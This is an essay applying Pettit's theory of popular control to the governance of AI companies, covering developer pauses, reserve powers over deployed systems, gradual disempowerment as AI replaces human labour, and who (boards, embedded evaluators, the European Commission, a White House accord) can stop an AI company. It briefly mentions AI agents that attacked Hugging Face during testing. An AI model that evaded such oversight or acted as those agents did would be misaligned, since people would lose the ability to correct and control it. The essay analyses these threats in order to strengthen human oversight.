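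The sceptics have a stronger point when they say that the pauses were short. An 11-day pause shows only that the company expected more harm from continuing than from stopping for 11 days. Whenever a company sees a 20 per cent chance of losing 100, it will accept a pause that loses it 5 and removes the danger, but refuse one that loses it 30. Its record of small losses would look the same as that of a company willing to lose 50. The best evidence about a costly pause is still the statement in Anthropic's policy that it can't commit to following its own safety recommendations unilaterally.

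The pauses also became easier to defend as more companies paused. By the autumn, public alarm was high and OpenAI and Anthropic were both calling for slower development, so a company that paused risked less with its investors and could expect its main rival to lose some time too. A readiness to pause that depends on such conditions isn't as settled as virtual control requires, and people outside the companies cannot preserve it if the conditions change.

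The record of 2026 therefore supports the favourable reading for delays of weeks, and perhaps of a few months in the case of Mythos. It gives little reason to expect a company to stop for a year while a rival carries on. All of these stops concerned research or models that the public didn't yet have. Neither company had to withdraw a product that millions of people were using at work every day, and stopping would be hardest then because so many people would be relying on the product.

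## Who holds the reserve power, and on whose behalf

Suppose forty cities copy the housing benefit system, and all forty versions run on one company's model. Each city has an alert official with a working stop button. Then the company updates the model, making it slightly stricter with people whose earnings vary from month to month. In each city only a few more claims fail, too few to justify a halt. An official who halts her system anyway leaves her claimants waiting while the other thirty-nine systems keep running. A family that moves to another of these cities to escape the new rule is still subject to it.

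Even if all forty officials noticed the change and were able and willing to stop their systems, none of them could alter what the systems do together. Only the company, or somebody with power over it, can do that. The AI developers that paused work in 2026 had the same problem, since each could stop its own training but not its rivals'. So it matters who holds the reserve power over the whole arrangement, and who controls the holder.

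### What a people needs to control its government

In *On the People's Terms*, Pettit sets four requirements for a people to control its state. Citizens must share influence over it equally. Their influence must be *unconditioned*, meaning it doesn't depend on the state's permission. It must also be strong enough to make a difference, and it must push the state in a direction they find acceptable. The condominium in Pettit's earlier essay, *De la República a la Democracia* (2009), helps to explain these requirements. It is a building whose apartment owners run it together through an elected committee.

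Equal influence starts with a vote for each owner, but votes may not be enough. Suppose three of the twenty apartments are on the ground floor, and their owners lose every vote about who pays for the lift. A summary of Pettit's views by IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, calls people in this position a *sticky minority*. Pettit proposes letting individuals challenge decisions as well as vote on them, and having somebody other than the committee hear the challenge.

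If the committee could cancel an election whenever it expected to lose, the owners' influence would be conditioned, because they would be voting by its permission. Pettit thinks the owners' readiness to resist prevents this. Simpson explains that for a whole country, resistance includes voting, protest, civil disobedience and, in the extreme case, revolution.

The owners need more than elections to make their influence effective. They can require the committee to follow general rules, publish its plans, hear objections, open its books to an auditor and leave the inside of people's homes alone. They can also take some decisions away from it. For example, old and young owners have opposed interests in how much the building saves for the future, so the owners might let an independent adviser set the rate. For a similar reason, Pettit doesn't want elected politicians to draw the boundaries of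 their own districts.

A direction can be acceptable without the owners agreeing on every decision. They may all think that the building should keep its value and that parties shouldn't make the neighbours miserable. These shared considerations rule out many proposals, and the owners can choose among the rest by a vote, an expert's report or even a lottery. Pettit suggests a *tough-luck test* for whether this is working. If scaffolding goes up outside one owner's window, she should be able to regard it as bad luck, which she can't do if it never goes up outside the chairman's window.

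It isn't enough for those in charge to choose well. Pettit imagines a committee that governs a country and always acts on considerations that everybody thinks relevant. He says it would still dominate people, because nothing forces it to act that way. The same applies to a company that trains its model to weigh everyone's interests and publishes the principles it used. The principles may be excellent, but if the company can rewrite them whenever it likes, its users have no more control over it than the country's people have over the committee.

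Citizens can have virtual control of their government without constantly supervising it, as long as somebody is watching and the rest would respond to an abuse. In *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, Pettit (2025) allows for control by people who are ready to protest if they see an abuse, and for independent groups and inspectorates that act as their proxies. In the condominium, an owner who checks the accounts because she is angry about her own bill also helps the other owners.

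Dzoba, in *Guarding Against Imperium*, thinks Pettit's institutions would leave ordinary citizens too weak. Elected legislators have a kind of influence that other people lack, and Dzoba wants citizens to have their own means of checking officials and affecting laws directly. With AI, that might mean a right to force an inquiry into a system once enough people had asked for one, so that people with complaints wouldn't have to rely on a representative taking an interest.

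### A people strong enough to gang up

Simpson thinks Pettit's solution recreates the problem. The people can restrain a government only if they could resist it together, just as ten holiday-makers might reach a drowning swimmer by linking arms when none of them could do it alone. But a group that could bring down a government could also crush any one of its neighbours. Simpson concludes that everyone is dominated either by the state or by the people. Pettit can't reply that the people mean well, because he says that a kindly master still dominates.

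In Simpson's example, a slave has three kind masters. Any two of them could overpower him, but none could do it alone. Simpson says the slave is still unfree, because he depends on the masters not changing their minds and would be wise to keep flattering them.

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that a group has the power to interfere only if it could act as things stand. Its members must know that they share the aim, know that the others know it too, and have a plan they can all follow. A woman who jogs through a park every evening passes many pairs of neighbours who could overpower her together. Even two who wanted to would probably never find out about each other, because asking strangers to join in a mugging is risky. Lovett and Pettit contrast this with a café in the American South in the early twentieth century. The white customers all knew that if one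 of them ordered a Black customer out, the others would back him up, so they dominated that customer even if nobody gave the order.

Lovett and Pettit think that the people of a healthy democracy are organised to resist an abusive government but not to form a mob against a random neighbour. Everyone knows that protests against such a government would attract support, and civic groups are ready to organise them. The same habits would make it hard to recruit a mob. Lovett and Pettit accept that a people may lose its ability to resist if the government intimidates it or if most citizens stop caring about politics.

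This is a good answer for the random neighbour, but it is less reassuring for someone from a widely disliked group. The café example shows that a hostile majority can cooperate with little planning. Lovett and Pettit rely on government to make such cooperation harder.

AI could remove that protection by making cooperation unnecessary. An official who commands a thousand AI agents doesn't have to find out whether anyone else shares her aims. In Simpson's example, one master with enough machines could overpower the slave without help, and the kindness of the other two masters would no longer protect him. A reserve power over AI is therefore dangerous if the wrong people hold it, even if they act in the public's name.

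One safeguard is to limit what the holder can order. The public's representatives might be able to stop the benefit system, or change how it treats variable earnings for everyone, but not tell it to refuse a particular family. The condominium has the same safeguard, since its committee must act on general rules.

The public also has to be organised enough to use the power. In the forty cities, each rejected family sees only its own letter. If the cities published their refusal rates side by side, families would learn that others had the same complaint, and each would know that the others had learned this too. They would also need a way to act on it, such as a petition that forces a review. Without both, they are like the park's would-be muggers, who are numerous enough to act but can't coordinate.

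### Whether there is a direction everyone would accept

Even a public that can act together has to agree on what it wants. Ingham (2015), in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, points out that Pettit requires a direction people actually accept, not one they ought to accept. Ingham doubts that a Christian fundamentalist, a secular liberal, a hedge fund manager and an assembly-line worker would all accept the same direction, even if they all wanted to live as equals.

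In Ingham's view, Pettit's model of democracy delivers something weaker, a government that breaks no norm that everyone accepts. A student can accept the university's grading rules and still reject her grade. Similarly, a policy could satisfy every shared norm and still be acceptable to nobody, because each citizen thought it broke some further norm of her own.

Control of this kind can also respond to people in perverse ways. In Ingham's example, a government chooses among three policies, here called A, B and C. It likes C best, then A, then B. The norms that its two citizens might hold permit different policies:

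| Norm | Policies it permits |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | A, B and C |
| Fair equality of opportunity | A and B |
| Merit | B |
| Priority for the worst off | A |

At first both citizens accept efficiency and equality of opportunity, and the second also accepts merit. Their shared norms exclude C, so the government chooses A, which the second citizen dislikes because only B satisfies merit. She then gives up merit and equality of opportunity and adopts priority for the worst off, which makes A the only policy she accepts. But efficiency is now the only norm the two citizens share, so her change of mind frees the government to replace A with C, and it does.

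Ingham proves that if popular control works as Pettit models it, either the government sometimes responds perversely or a single citizen's views determine policy, as a dictator's would.

AI developers face the same difficulty if they try to govern a model by principles that everyone shares. Suppose there are twenty candidate principles, and each group in society has a 95 per cent chance of accepting any one of them, independently of the others. About twelve principles would have every group's support if there were ten groups, but only one or two would if there were fifty. The developer decides whatever the shared principles leave open, so it has more discretion when the public is more diverse.

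One response is a theory of popular control that doesn't need a single popular will, which Ingham later developed in *Rule by multiple majorities*. Pettit can also appeal to fair procedures and say that people who lose under them have only had bad luck, but then people have to agree on what is fair. *The Limits of Popular Control over Government* argues that popular control can't prevent domination unless people accept disputed judgments about freedom and equality, which Pettit had hoped to do without.

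The objection is weaker against a reserve power than against everyday governing. People who disagree about who deserves housing benefit may still agree that a system that loses their documents has to stop. A veto requires only enough agreement about what is intolerable. Choosing a replacement is harder, and if people can't agree on one, the company's system may return by default.

Groups can also contradict themselves about whether to stop, which Pettit calls the *discursive dilemma*. Suppose three councillors will halt the benefit system only if it makes more mistakes than the old caseworkers did and its mistakes are harder to correct.

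| | More mistakes? | Harder to correct? | Halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Councillor 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Councillor 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority believes that both conditions requiring a halt are met, yet votes against the halt. The council should decide before any crisis whether it will vote on the conditions or on the halt itself. Otherwise, whoever controls the agenda will choose the method that gives the answer they want.

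### Keeping the decision open

Pettit's remarks on "robotic rule" come at the end of a longer argument about what could justify a state's power. As with the kindly master, neither good results nor a virtuous ruler is enough, so he concludes that a legitimate state must not impose an independent will on its citizens. A state could meet that condition if no will were involved. He quickly rejects leaving everything to an invisible hand, which couldn't make laws or punish people for breaking them. The remaining option is a robot built to do whatever citizens might wish.

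Pettit's more durable objection to the robot is that citizens need a way to reopen the decision to keep it. Even if the robot has no will of its own, it still subjects people to the will of founders they never met.

Even a unanimous founding vote wouldn't prevent domination. Pettit gives the example of the slave contract, which existed on the margins of Roman life. A foreigner might agree, more or less voluntarily, to become a slave in order to live in Rome, but he would still have a master afterwards. Being able to leave protects people only if they can go somewhere that doesn't dominate them, and Pettit notes that every state might dominate its members. Similarly, a city that can choose among three AI suppliers is still dominated if none of them answers to the public.

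To keep the decision open, the city needs a fallback and people who can run it, as earlier sections explained, and a sensible voting rule as well as a clause in the law. If removing the system takes a two-thirds majority, it will stay even when 60 per cent of residents want it gone. They could end it if the system instead lapsed every ten years unless a majority renewed it.

Pettit prefers constitutional change to require a large majority drawn from opposing groups, so that no one faction can capture the constitution. That is a good reason to make limits on an AI system hard to relax, but a poor one for making the system hard to remove, because the dangerous faction may be the one that installed it. The city could require two-thirds of residents to give the system new powers and only a simple majority to take powers away.

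### When institutions no longer need people

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that a people could keep every legal right described so far and still lose control. States and companies serve people partly because voters and customers ask them to, but also because they depend on them. Companies need workers and buyers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems replace people in these roles, institutions have less reason to do what people want, even if nobody seizes power and no machine disobeys.

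Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states that live on oil revenue, which often give their citizens little say because they don't depend on taxing them. They also think losses in one area would cause losses in others. Companies that grew rich by replacing workers could use the money to influence politics and culture, and so make it easier to replace more people.

Suppose taxes on wages bring in half of a government's revenue, and a fifth of workers go on strike. The government loses a tenth of its revenue for as long as the strike lasts, which is a strong reason to negotiate. If wage taxes have shrunk to a tenth of revenue, the same strike takes away only 2 per cent, even though the right to strike hasn't changed.

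In Pettit's terms, the people's influence would become conditioned. They would still vote, but the government would no longer need them to run the country, which is what used to stop it from ignoring the vote. They would lose some of their power to change events, whereas Markell worried that people could suffer by having no part in events even if they kept that power.

One reply is that people could have influence without working if they owned the machines, through shares, pension funds or taxes on AI companies. That would help with income, but owners rely on the state to enforce their property rights. If the state no longer needs its citizens, their shares are safe only while it chooses to enforce those rights.

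Pensioners are a better counterexample. Most do no paid work, but democratic governments are very careful not to anger them because they vote. Norway was already a long-standing democracy when it found oil, and it has stayed one. So institutions can outlast the dependence that helped create them, especially if they were strong beforehand. But Norway still needs Norwegians to staff its ministries and police its streets, and its pensioners' children pay taxes, so neither case shows what happens when a government needs hardly anyone.

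AI might also strengthen the public. An assistant working for a citizen could read the budget, find others with the same complaint and draft a legal challenge. This would supply much of the shared knowledge and planning that Lovett and Pettit require, but the assistant might not do it against the interests of the company that made it.

Kulveit and colleagues are making a forecast, and the replies show that the outcome isn't inevitable. It depends on how much human work AI replaces and how quickly. Still, their argument is a reason to establish the public's powers early, while people can bargain for them with labour and taxes they may not be able to offer later.

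### Who could stop an AI company today

A company's board has the broadest legal power over it. Directors can demand any internal document, cancel a product or dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he hadn't been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted him out left the board. They could use their power only if the staff and investors tolerated it.

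Anthropic tried to make its board less dependent on investors. It created a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, to choose a majority of the directors. But Anthropic said in 2023 that a large enough majority of shareholders could change this arrangement without the trustees' agreement. The public has no vote in either company.

*Embedded evaluators* are outsiders who work inside a company and examine its systems as it develops them. Amodei proposed them in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to having them, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to an ANI report that month. Such evaluators could see problems that never show up in a finished model, including problems in how it behaves during training, which would fill a large gap in outside oversight.

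But access alone doesn't let evaluators stop anything. When OpenAI resumed training in October, METR and Redwood had not verified its repairs, and the company didn't need their approval. Evaluators could act as proxies for the public, like the independent groups in Pettit's account, if they were free to publish what they found. A company that has invited them voluntarily can stop inviting them, so their influence is conditioned on the company's willingness unless a law or an enforceable contract protects that influence.

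The European Commission can act without being invited. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, the large models that companies adapt to many uses. It can demand documents, test a model itself and ask for access to the source code. It can then require a company to fix a breach, reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of the company's worldwide annual turnover (about eleven days' sales) or €15 million, whichever is higher.

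By December 2026 the Commission had held these enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short to show whether it would be willing to withdraw a model that European hospitals and offices relied on. The rules also have gaps. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The duties apply mainly to models a company places on the European market, so they may not cover a research model used only inside the laboratory, even though the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still being tested.

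A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, and businesses that build on a model can complain about its provider, but neither can order the Commission to act. The European Parliament can dismiss the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote, but that is a blunt way to influence a decision about one model.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 has much less force. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The auditor might learn a good deal, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. According to NDTV Profit, Trump called it "morally binding". He also said he would name somebody to oversee it. Anyone he appoints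 will answer to him, so citizens can influence the overseer only through the president.

| Holder | What it can see | What it can stop | Who can make it act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company board | Anything inside the company, if it asks | Any project or product | Whoever appoints the directors, and in practice staff and investors |
| Embedded evaluators | Development work, as far as the company allows | Nothing, unless the company or a law gives them a veto | Their own organisation |
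| European Commission | Documents, test results and, if needed, source code | Sale of a model in the EU | Parliament and the courts, indirectly |
| White House accord | What auditors and the companies report | Nothing by legal force | The president, by persuasion |

Of the four, the Commission comes closest to meeting Pettit's requirements. Its authority comes from law, companies can't revoke it, and Europeans have some influence over the institutions that appoint it. But that influence is remote, and people elsewhere have none, even when they use the same model. The Commission's task is also narrow. It can require a company to obey the Act and deal with serious risks, but it can't decide what a model should be for.

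A board can redirect AI, but it doesn't answer to the public. So people whom citizens didn't choose hold most of this power, while the public bodies that citizens can influence mostly have only the power to object. Legislatures could close this gap with new laws, though each could do so only for its own country.

The officials in the forty cities could start without waiting for one. If each city provides 1 per cent of the company's revenue, the company can easily afford to lose one city but not all forty. The cities could compare their refusal rates every month and write the same clause into all forty contracts, letting them reject an update together and keep the old version running in the meantime. They would then be what Lovett and Pettit call a capable team, and their residents could vote out the councillors who ran it.
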